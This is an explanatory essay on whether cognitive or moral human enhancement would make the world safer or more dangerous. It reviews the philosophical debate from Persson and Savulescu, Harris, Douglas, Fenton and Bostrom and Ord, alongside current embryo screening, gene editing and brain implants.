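# Human Enhancement and Safety: Whether Smarter or Morally Improved People Would Make the World Safer or More Dangerous

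## What enhancement means and what would count as safer

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation, implants or genetics to improve the abilities or character of people who are not ill. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it would make the world safer, because more capable people can both prevent and cause more harm.

The present debate began in 2008 with two papers in a special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defended using biomedical means to improve one's own motives. In the other, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that making people cleverer without making them morally better would help the malicious few to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, found 85 articles on the subject by April 2014, and complained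 that many overrated what the science could deliver and hardly any discussed side effects.

People worried about artificial intelligence took up the subject later. Some of them hope that much more intelligent humans could solve alignment before anyone builds superhuman AI. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and humanity want, and superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In June 2025 around 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new reproductive technology, including editing embryos to make people smarter and stronger. The host was the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. The venue serves as a home base for the rationalists, a community that is organised around the online forum LessWrong and is particularly interested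 in the risks of AI.

### Enhancement and treatment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard definition of an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether an intervention counts as an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

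The line between treatment and enhancement is harder to draw in practice. One approach counts as treatment whatever the medical profession's standards endorse, but then the line moves whenever doctors change their habits. Another defines treatment as returning people to what is normal for their age and sex, but vaccines raise resistance to disease above the normal range, and almost everyone regards them as proper medicine. A third requires a diagnosable disease, so growth hormone is treatment for a child who lacks it and enhancement for a short child whose levels are normal. However, doctors can always define new diseases. Some philosophers drop the distinction and define enhancement as any biological or psychological change that improves a person's chances of a good life. A book review from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that this definition would include nutrition,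 sports training and academic study, which leaves it unclear why enhancement is controversial.

The distinction between treatment and enhancement matters for two practical reasons. A sick person may accept side effects that would outweigh the benefits for a healthy person. And a drug that brings an impaired brain back to normal may do nothing for a brain that already works well, so results from patients are weak evidence about everyone else. But the distinction will not keep enhancement out of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most tools that could enhance will first reach the market as treatments, and healthy people will then get them "off-label", for purposes that no regulator approved.

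### Intelligence, empathy and moral character

Cognitive enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's ability to learn, remember, reason or solve problems. The usual measure is IQ. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores spread, at 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, about one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

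Much of the argument about safety concerns strong enhancement, a rise of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, which is far more than anyone has achieved so far. It would take an average person to between 130 and 150, and only about one person in 2,300 now scores above 150. The scale ranks people against each other, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. It also has an upper limit in practice. Someone who starts at 145 and gains 50 points would be at 195, a score that about one person in eight billion should reach. Test makers cannot find a sample of such people to calibrate the test on, so claims about what people at that level would do are extrapolations.

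Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct. Upbringing and education have the same aim, but in this debate the term nearly always means biomedical methods. Douglas uses a narrower definition that covers only motives. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that gives good reason to expect that her motives, taken together, will be better than they would otherwise have been. One motive may therefore get worse if the rest improve enough. Douglas does not claim that the enhanced person will have a better character or even behave better, which is a large reservation where safety is concerned, because people do harm through their conduct.

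Empathy is a separate trait, and the word covers two abilities. One is sharing other people's distress or pleasure, and the other is working out what they think, want and fear. A person can have one without the other. A good swindler, for example, understands people well but may not share their feelings at all. Moral character is broader than either ability because it includes settled dispositions, such as honesty and self-control, that a person can have without much warmth.

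Whether more empathy makes someone morally better depends partly on the moral theory and partly on the person. According to the philosopher Mark Rowlands, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a follower of David Hume, who founded morality on sentiment, might well say that it does. A follower of Kant would look instead for a stronger capacity to test one's motives against principle, and an Aristotelian for practical wisdom. Douglas says that extra sympathy might improve someone who feels little of it, but hardly someone already overwhelmed by it, and that love may be the right motive for a parent, while a judge needs legal reasoning. An experiment that raises people's scores on an empathy questionnaire therefore doesn't necessarily enhance them morally. To avoid the disagreement, Douglas focuses on what he calls counter-moral emotions, such as racial aversion or impulsive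 aggression, which people of almost any moral outlook would want to weaken.

### The means and where they stand

- Stimulants, such as methylphenidate (Ritalin): doctors prescribe them for attention disorders, and some healthy students take them to study.
- Hormones and psychedelics, such as oxytocin and psilocybin: researchers give them to volunteers to see whether trust or empathy changes, but no regulator has approved them for improving anyone's morals.
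- Brain stimulation, with magnetic pulses or weak currents through the scalp: clinicians use it against depression, and researchers test it on healthy volunteers.
- Implants, electrodes in or on the brain: one is on sale for paralysed patients in China, and others are in trials with patients.
- Embryo selection, choosing which embryo from fertility treatment to implant by comparing genetic predictions: American companies already sell it, with predictions of intelligence included.
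- Gene editing, altering the DNA of an embryo: it remains at the laboratory stage, and American law forbids using it to make babies.

Brain implants are currently used only for medical purposes, although they attract the grandest hopes for enhancement. NEO, a Chinese device the size of a coin, rests on the membrane around the brain and picks up signals through eight sensors. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) calls it the first invasive implant that decodes intended movement to win approval for routine use outside a trial. The approval, granted in March 2026, covers people with spinal cord injuries. Patients use their thoughts to steer an air-driven glove, and People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* describes one who could again pick up a cup and drink from it. Neuralink,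 Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 trial participants worldwide in January 2026, according to Reuters. In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, the kind that companies run to win approval, in patients with the paralysing disease ALS, according to *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026). These devices send commands from the brain to a glove or a cursor and are not built to improve memory or reasoning.

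Embryo selection for intelligence rests on the polygenic score, a prediction of a trait that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. For each variant a laboratory counts how many copies the embryo carries (none, one or two) and multiplies the count by that variant's estimated effect:

$$S = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

Here each $x$ is a number of copies, each $\beta$ is an effect that researchers have estimated from large groups of people, and $n$ can run into the thousands. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people also tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, so part of what looks like a genetic effect comes from their surroundings. Companies still sell the scores. One client of the New York company Nucleus Genomics told CBS News that she had paid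 about $10,000 for screening (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). Stein (2026) reported in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that a competitor, Herasight, also screens for IQ. Two American professional bodies, one for reproductive medicine and one for medical genetics, discourage using such scores to choose non-medical traits.

Gene editing would change a couple's embryos rather than only select among them. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for three years. Newer editing tools are more precise, and Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) reported in June that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. At least two American startups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, want to take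 the technique further. Origin presents its work as a way to prevent inherited disease, and its chief executive denies any interest in enhancement. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) found that most scientists still think it is too early to make babies from edited embryos, and Congress bars the FDA from considering such experiments.

### Telling whether an intervention works

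People who take a pill for concentration may concentrate better simply because they expect to. To account for this, researchers run placebo-controlled trials, in which they randomly assign volunteers to the drug or to an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient. Ideally, neither the volunteers nor the people who score the tests know who got which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the drug. Brain stimulation studies use a sham session instead of a placebo pill, with the equipment in place but little or no current. Placebo control works less well for psychedelics, because most volunteers soon notice whether they have taken one.

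Trials usually report their results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). If people on a drug recall 21 words from a list on average, people on placebo recall 20, and the standard deviation in both groups is 5, then *d* is (21 − 20) / 5, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.2, a randomly chosen person from the drug group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the placebo group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing. With an effect of 0.8, this would happen about 71% of the time.

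An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would equal 3 IQ points, and strong enhancement would require an effect of 2 to 3.3. This conversion overstates the benefit of most drugs, because IQ summarises many different tests and a gain on one, such as a word list, may not carry over to the others.

### Safer for whom

An intervention can be safer for the person who undergoes it, for the people around that person, or for humanity as a whole. The enhanced person's safety depends on side effects and on how their life goes afterwards. The people around them are safer if the enhanced person becomes less likely to hurt, cheat or neglect them. Humanity's safety depends on the risk of catastrophes, above all on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Persson and Savulescu use a similar concept, ultimate harm, which is harm that makes worthwhile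 life on Earth permanently impossible.

A change can improve one of these and worsen another. Imagine a drug that makes a man much more trusting and generous. His family and colleagues have less to fear from him, but he is easier to swindle. Specker and colleagues found this worry, that vicious people could exploit virtuous ones, in many of the articles they reviewed. If millions took the drug, it might become easier for countries to cooperate against a pandemic, but also for a demagogue to win a following.

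Cognitive enhancement more often draws the opposite objection, that the enhanced person gains and everyone else loses, as when a sharper candidate takes the job. Whether an enhancement helps or harms can also depend on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that faster reflexes might help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more likely to make errors.

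Gains in everyday safety may also be small compared with a slight change in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an intervention prevented 200,000 killings a year but raised the yearly chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, that added risk amounts to an expected loss of 800,000 lives a year, four times the number saved, not counting the generations who would never be born. Likewise, an enhancement that had no effect on crime or kindness could be very valuable if it lowered the risk of extinction by the same amount. No trial could detect either change. A trial with a few hundred volunteers can show whether a drug causes headaches or makes people share more money with a stranger in a laboratory, but the risk to humanity may depend on what a few unusual people do once, decades later.

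## Philosophical arguments about making people smarter

Much of the debate about whether smarter people would endanger the world goes back to Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), trace the problem to human evolution. For most of history, people lived in societies where everyone knew each other, and their simple tools affected only the immediate surroundings and the near future. Technology now reaches the whole planet, but people's sense of justice still applies mainly to their own group. Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the 2008 argument in full. It has four premises and a conclusion:

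1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Science increasingly allows small groups, and even individuals, to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will certainly want to do such harm, unless moral enhancement reaches nearly everyone.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is impossible now and will probably remain so in the near future.
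5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still, until people find effective moral enhancement and use it.

Persson and Savulescu worry most about ultimate harm, which a few states gained the power to cause with nuclear weapons in the middle of the twentieth century. They expect that many more people, perhaps millions, will gain that power this century.

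### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu noted in 2008 that the Virginia Tech gunman killed 32 people in a couple of minutes in 2007, and argued that hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save that many lives so quickly. Harris calls this claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save as many lives in as little time. Vaccines have saved far more lives. Smallpox killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination programme, which the World Health Organization intensified in 1967, wiped it out.

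Persson and Savulescu answer that such rescues depend on circumstances that the rescuer doesn't control. Schuringa could save 290 people only because someone else had put them in danger, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. Eradicating smallpox took ten years, a vaccine and the cooperation of every country, but someone who deliberately released the virus could start a global epidemic much faster. They also compare a life to a house of cards, because a killer needs to remove only one of the countless conditions that keep a person alive to take away everything good in that person's future. A rescuer secures one condition on one occasion, and the person's survival still depends on all the others. Likewise, someone might permanently end worthwhile life on Earth, but nobody can guarantee that it will continue for ever.

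This is a good argument that a person acting alone has more opportunities to kill than to save. But having the opportunity to kill doesn't make someone likely to do it. Nearly all drivers pass crowds all their lives without steering into one. Protection also rarely depends on people acting alone. Persson and Savulescu themselves note that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from harming the hundreds of people they could kill. Humanity's safety depends on whether organised protection can keep up with the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

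### How destructive power spreads

The scientist Michael Nielsen shares the worry about small groups. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will one day produce a "recipe for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group of ordinary education and means could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 but did not threaten humanity, because his means were limited. In the 1980s and 1990s, the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo looked without success for weapons that would kill nearly everyone.

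No one knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one if research continues under present institutions, though he does not argue for this in detail. He suspects economists are more sceptical than physicists because they have less sense of what is physically possible. Whether a recipe would be ruinous also depends on what people have done beforehand. A germ that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. But some recipes, which Nielsen calls dominant, might defeat any defence.

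People can cause catastrophes without malice. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots, and gives the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous, but reply that they only claimed moral enhancement was necessary to remove the danger, not that it was sufficient.

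*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) separates weapons, which people build to destroy, from dangers that grow through apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. Persson and Savulescu's premise that a small minority of malign people can do enormous damage applies to weapons, but not to climate change, which a few people cannot cause by themselves. A moderate improvement in most people's motives could help against dangers of apathy even if the worst people refused it.

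### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these premises work together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that $N$ people have the knowledge and equipment to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them has the same small chance $p$ of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person does not cause a catastrophe is $1-p$. The chance that none of them does is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $N$ times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

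$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose each person with the means to cause a catastrophe has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year. If 10,000 people have the means, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If science spreads the means to 10 million people, the yearly risk rises to 63%, even though each person is no more likely to use them.

If moral enhancement halved everyone's $p$, the yearly risk with 10 million capable people would fall from 63% to 39%. This would only delay the danger a little, because the risk over five years would still be 92%, compared with 99% without the enhancement. Returning the risk to 0.1% a year would require cutting $p$ a thousandfold.

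It also matters who takes the enhancement, because people are not equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 10 million are malign, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in a given year, and that the others would never attack anyone. The risk is again 63%, and it stays at 63% if everyone except the malign 1,000 becomes kinder. Persson and Savulescu saw this difficulty and wrote in 2008 that moral enhancement would have to extend to everyone, and that it should be compulsory once it was safe and effective, which raises a separate question about freedom.

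The example so far leaves out defence, which we can include by splitting $p$ into the yearly chance that a person attempts a catastrophe and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If these are 1 in a million and 10%, their product is still 1 in 10 million. Better vaccines, earlier detection of outbreaks and tighter control of dangerous materials would make attempts less likely to succeed.

| People with the means | Yearly chance that each makes an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
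|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 10% | 39% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Making attacks ten times less likely to succeed cuts the yearly risk from 63% to about 10%. Making people ten times less likely to attempt an attack would cut the risk just as much, but would-be attackers would have to accept the treatment, while defence doesn't need their consent.

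The result therefore depends mostly on whether defence improves as fast as the number of capable people grows. If cognitive enhancement gives a thousand times more people the means, the world becomes more dangerous unless attempts also become a thousand times less likely to succeed. Persson and Savulescu's premise that harming is easier than helping is in effect a prediction that defence will fall behind. A dominant recipe for ruin would make this much more likely. Suppose one attempt in ten uses a weapon that defence does nothing to stop, so these attempts still succeed 10% of the time. Even perfect protection against all other weapons would then leave a yearly risk of about 10%.

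Smarter people might also reduce dangers that don't come from malice, so the net effect of cognitive enhancement could depend on how many potential attackers already exist. Suppose that 10,000 potential attackers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, and that pandemics, climate change and accidents add another 0.4%. If enhancement doubles the number of potential attackers but halves the other risks, the total falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. But if there are already 10 million potential attackers, doubling their number raises the annual risk of an attack from 63% to 86%, which far outweighs the reduction of 0.2 percentage points in the other risks.

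### Whether to hold cognitive enhancement back

Critics have read the 2008 paper as advice to slow science down. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, quotes a passage in which Persson and Savulescu wrote that the growth of knowledge, even by traditional means, will be bad for us, and worse if enhancement accelerates it. They replied that they had called progress worse in only one respect and had left the overall balance open. They later speculated that, as long as people cannot handle the means of ultimate harm responsibly, technological development has been for the worse, all things considered, since it gave people those means. But they deny that they want to halt cognitive enhancement.

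Fenton also criticizes Persson and Savulescu's lottery analogy. They thought it "almost crazy" to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and they saw scientific progress as a similar gamble for people who already live well. In expected value, the lottery is a bad bet whenever everything you have is worth more than twice the prize, so the analogy works only if the prize is small. Fenton objects that it is small only for people who already live well, and that people who live with disease, disability or failing crops could gain a great deal from faster science. She also rejects the idea that one person's cognitive gain is usually everyone else's loss, because some enhancements are worth more to each person when others have them too.

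Fenton argues that giving up cognitive enhancement could also lead to human extinction, since smarter scientists might learn to reverse climate change. Persson and Savulescu give special weight to even a slight risk of catastrophe, but this does not settle whether to pursue enhancement if both choices carry such a risk.

Fenton's most awkward objection for Persson and Savulescu is that biomedical moral enhancement requires a great deal of new science, which smarter researchers would produce sooner. Holding back cognitive enhancement would delay the remedy, while speeding it up would give the malign minority new weapons in the meantime. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral enhancement depends on science. They say that because they consider moral enhancement urgent, it would hardly be coherent for them to put on hold the cognitive enhancement that might be needed to find it. They propose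 letting cognitive enhancement speed up research and directing some of that research towards moral enhancement. *The current debate*, a later article, argues that their direct reply to Fenton left this objection unanswered, and suggests combining cognitive and moral enhancement, which it calls "integrated neuroenhancement".

Pursuing both cognitive and moral enhancement is a reasonable policy, but it does not remove the danger that Fenton described. Research that speeds up moral enhancement can also speed up the development of weapons, and the outcome depends on which arrives first. Persson and Savulescu admit that finding moral enhancement will take time, "quite possibly too much time".

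Harris's main objection to waiting for moral enhancement is that people die every day of causes that faster science might have prevented. He cites the historian Barrington Moore Jr's point that people who dwell on the horrors of revolution tend to forget "the violence of normal times". The wait would also be long, because researchers would first have to perfect moral enhancement, then everyone would have to take it, and no one would know whether it had worked until much later. Harris regards science and education as the only proven moral enhancement so far.

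Persson and Savulescu answer that nobody has to choose between the two kinds of enhancement. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because Harris's argument about delay applies only to someone who would actually delay. The remaining dispute is over whether biomedical moral enhancement can work at all and how much effort it deserves.

### A proposal for doing both

Emma Gordon and Viola Ragonese think that Harris read Persson and Savulescu fairly, since Persson and Savulescu had called the risk of cognitive enhancement unacceptable without moral enhancement. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), Gordon and Ragonese propose a two-stage solution. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would get stronger cognitive enhancers as these became available, and only after psychological screening. Once these researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement,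 anyone could choose to have it, and those who did could then have cognitive enhancement too.

They consider four objections:

- The enhanced researchers would not yet be morally enhanced. Gordon and Ragonese reply that a small and carefully chosen group is far less likely than the whole population to include someone who wants to destroy humanity.
- The enhancers could leak to the public. They concede this, but consider it a smaller danger than going without moral enhancement.
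- Discoveries come from teams, so making individuals smarter might achieve little. They answer that people with better memory and focus would do their own part better and check their colleagues' work more reliably.
- Enhancement could widen inequality. They say that the limits on access at the start, and the offer to everyone later, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

With the invented numbers used above, 1,000 enhanced researchers would add a risk of only 0.01% a year. The weak point is the screening. Suppose that one person in a million wants to destroy humanity, and that a test catches 99% of such people but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it would flag about 10,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. A research programme could accept turning away 1% of its applicants, but there are too few real cases to establish whether the test catches 99%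 of the dangerous people or 9%.

Controlling the drug would not be enough either, because Persson and Savulescu's premise is about knowledge, and an enhanced researcher's discovery can spread to people who have never taken an enhancer.

### Whether cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that people can tell moral enhancement apart from cognitive enhancement. Any plan to promote moral enhancement first depends on that distinction. They think cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which needs more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make informed everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but he isn't wise. Most writers on wisdom hold that a wise person cannot be wicked, so someone who tries to make people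 wiser is already trying to make them morally better.

Carter and Gordon then argue in the other direction. Moral improvement involves emotions such as gratitude and compassion, and many philosophers believe that emotions are judgements or at least include them. Feeling grateful, for example, partly means judging that someone has done you a favour. If these philosophers are right, it makes little sense to improve people's moral emotions without improving how they think.

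Persson and Savulescu can accept much of this. They grant that moral enhancement may require cognitive enhancement, and deny only that cognitive enhancement is enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. The argument about wisdom also relies on a broad concept of cognitive enhancement. A drug could improve memory and reasoning without making anyone wiser or less willing to harm others.

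Carter and Gordon's practical advice, which does not depend on the argument about wisdom, is to judge each intervention by its effects, such as whether it makes people treat each other better or worse and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. Alternatively, one can start from a particular threat and ask which human traits contribute to it. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015) describes cases where this advice would help. A drug might make soldiers forget what they have done, so that they could commit atrocities repeatedly without trauma. A ruthless businessman might suppress his altruism to become more efficient. Some people might enhance themselves so far that they could no longer sympathise with everyone else. In the worked example, such changes would raise both the chance that a person attempts harm and the number of people able to cause it.

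### The reversal test

Fenton noticed that the fear of cognitive enhancement seems to imply that intelligence has an optimum level, beyond which being smarter harms people. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) had already offered a way to challenge this idea. Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement method is medically safe and affordable, and ask only whether its long-term consequences would be good.

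Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that many opponents of enhancement have status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. A survey of California electricity customers illustrates this bias. Among customers with reliable service, 60% preferred to keep it, and only 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58% preferred their own service, and only 6% wanted the more reliable one.

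Bostrom and Ord use the reversal test to challenge the belief that raising everyone's intelligence would make the world worse. They ask people who hold this belief whether lowering everyone's intelligence would make the world better. Most say no, which commits them to the view that a small change in either direction would do harm. Few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be optimal in this sense, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were. Anyone who believes that it is must explain why, and if they cannot, Bostrom and Ord suspect bias.

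The test can also be applied to the worry that only the rich could afford enhancement. Anyone who opposes enhancement for this reason should consider whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. However, the test does not favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over what their children are like. He probably passes the test, since he seems to think that parents already have too much control.

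Bostrom and Ord discuss several arguments for keeping human intelligence at its present level. One is that evolution may already have produced the right level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But abstract reasoning is more useful now than it was on the savanna. The disadvantages of large brains also matter less today, since food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies whose heads are too big for the birth canal. Evolution also favours whatever helps people reproduce, which can include cheating and cruelty.

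Another defence appeals to the costs of transition. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better, because switching is expensive. Smarter children would likewise need new school curricula, and perhaps more demanding games. Bostrom and Ord reply that a society would bear these costs only once and enjoy the benefits permanently. This reply is convincing for school curricula but less so for catastrophes, because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits if attackers were ahead of defenders for a few decades during the transition.

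The third defence is that the risks are unknown. Bostrom and Ord answer that the benefits are unknown too. A tribe of Australopithecus, apelike ancestors of humans, could not have foreseen literature or music when deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern people. Greater intelligence might also protect humanity from pandemics and from threats that nobody yet understands. Persson and Savulescu, however, suggest that the average quality of human life may be no higher today than it was more than 25,000 years ago, when game was plentiful and disease rare.

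Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test to meet all these defences at once. In their example, a poison that no one can remove has entered the water supply. It will cause mild brain damage, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than before the accident. Adding fresh poison to keep intelligence where it is seems absurd. Yet leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. Anyone who would accept the therapy and refuse the fresh poison therefore has a strong reason to favour enhancement.

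Bostrom and Ord believe that anyone who refuses to poison the water supply has already taken evolution, transition costs and risk into account. This is doubtful, because most people would refuse whatever the consequences, and few would estimate how a small rise in intelligence affects the chance that someone builds a terrible weapon decades later.

Persson and Savulescu's position also gives a reason to oppose both raising and lowering intelligence. They see almost no chance of undoing humanity's destructive power. Less intelligent people would still have nuclear weapons and would probably look after them less well, while more intelligent people might invent something worse. Someone who reasons this way may have the facts wrong but needn't be biased. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that their test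 is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Someone could therefore welcome a gain of 5 IQ points and fear a gain of 50 without being inconsistent.

Philosophical arguments can show which assumptions the danger depends on, such as the balance between attack and defence and the behaviour of people who refuse moral enhancement, but they cannot measure any of these. None of these authors estimates how many people could cause a catastrophe, how often they would try, or whether a gain in intelligence would help attackers more than defenders. Records of real attackers may give some idea of how much skill matters, but there are no records of ultimate harm from which to calculate its probability.

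## Philosophical arguments about making people morally better

Persson and Savulescu propose to counter the dangers of greater intelligence by improving people's motives as well. Douglas makes a more modest case for moral enhancement that does not depend on any threat to humanity.

### Weakening bad motives

Douglas wanted to refute the view that biomedical enhancement would be wrong even if it were possible and legal. Opponents often argue that it would benefit the enhanced person at other people's expense. This objection mostly does not apply to improving people's motives, because better motives tend to benefit others.

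Douglas gives racial aversion and impulsive aggression as examples of counter-moral emotions. Racial aversion is a bad motive in itself, and it also interferes with good ones. It can bias someone who is trying to weigh two people's claims fairly and limit sympathy for members of the disliked group. Aggression is a less clear case. A bystander who sees one person attack another in the street may need an aggressive impulse, but the same impulse after a mild insult is harmful and makes it harder to think clearly. He therefore claims only that weakening some emotions would, in some circumstances, improve a person's motives. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* agrees that this could be useful even on a theory that bases morality on reason, because emotions can obstruct reasoning.

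Douglas then imagines a man called Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill. The pill weakens certain emotions and has no side effects, and Smith is free to refuse it. If he takes it, he does so for the best possible reasons. Jones is in the same position, except that she would have to weaken her emotions through reflection and effort. It seems clear that Jones has a moral reason to do this, and Douglas sees no relevant difference between her and Smith.

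Some familiar objections to enhancement have little force here. Michael Sandel's objection that enhancement shows a refusal to accept what nature has given us is implausible when nature has given someone a bad motive. Calling the pill "unnatural" is also a weak objection, because being unusual is not a fault in itself and most medicine is artificial too. The pill might change something central to Smith's personality, but he has no reason to preserve a trait that has no value.

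Another objection is that good people invite exploitation. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree on a quota so that fish stocks can recover. Neither can see the other's catch, but each knows the other's motives. Jim always does whatever benefits him most. In a second bay, Sally has the same agreement with Sam, who is equally selfish but values future fish stocks differently. The table gives the payoffs to Jim and Sam.

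| | If the partner overfishes | If the partner keeps to the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Jim keeps to the quota | 5 | 10 |
| Jim overfishes | 1 | 11 |
| Sam keeps to the quota | 1 | 10 |
| Sam overfishes | 5 | 9 |

Making one person honest can give another a reason to cheat. If Jim knows that Jack will cheat, Jim does better by keeping to the quota (a payoff of 5 rather than 1). If a pill makes Jack honest, Jim does better by cheating (11 rather than 10). Sam, however, cheats only if Sally does, so making Sally honest would stop Sam from cheating too. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner cheats whatever the other person does, so making the other person honest has no effect on the partner's choice. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement probably wouldn't increase cheating overall. His conclusion depends on how many real situations resemble Jim's, which he doesn't try to estimate.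 Some agreements between states could resemble Jim's situation, for example if one government became unable to break a treaty and its rivals knew it.

Harris doubts that a drug could weaken racial aversion, because he thinks that prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs, which evidence can correct. Douglas defends altering emotions directly in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism, but say that knowing racism to be false does not remove every hostile reaction. Harris replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that racist behaviour is the main problem, and that people can learn to be ashamed of their prejudices and not act on them. He adds that everyone seems to register other people's race automatically, yet only a minority are virulently racist, so the automatic response can't be very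 powerful. Persson and Savulescu suspect that tolerance is often a façade, and point to the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. But political leaders and armed groups organised much of that violence, so it is hard to say whether weaker aversions would have helped much.

Douglas accepts that even if it is permissible for Smith to take his pill, developing the pill or allowing its use might be wrong, because others could use the same technology to make people more selfish. His argument therefore leaves open whether such pills would make the world safer.

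### From permissible to urgent

Persson and Savulescu go much further and believe humanity may not survive without moral enhancement. In *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, they again trace the danger to a morality that evolved for small groups.

They want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and think that both have a biological basis. Their evidence is that identical twins tend to resemble each other in these traits, and that women on average have more empathy than men and commit fewer murders. One crude form of moral enhancement would therefore make men more like women in their capacity for sympathy. The difference between the sexes is suggestive evidence at best, since girls and boys also grow up under different expectations.

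In *How to be Good*, Harris argues that someone who feels little sympathy for the world's poor doesn't need moral enhancement, because knowing what is right is enough. He says that those who know it and still fail to act need only to stiffen their sinews. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that stiffening one's sinews must mean becoming more motivated, which is what they propose. They are right that a person who knows what to do and doesn't do it lacks something other than knowledge, but this doesn't settle whether a drug could supply it better than habit, law or social pressure.

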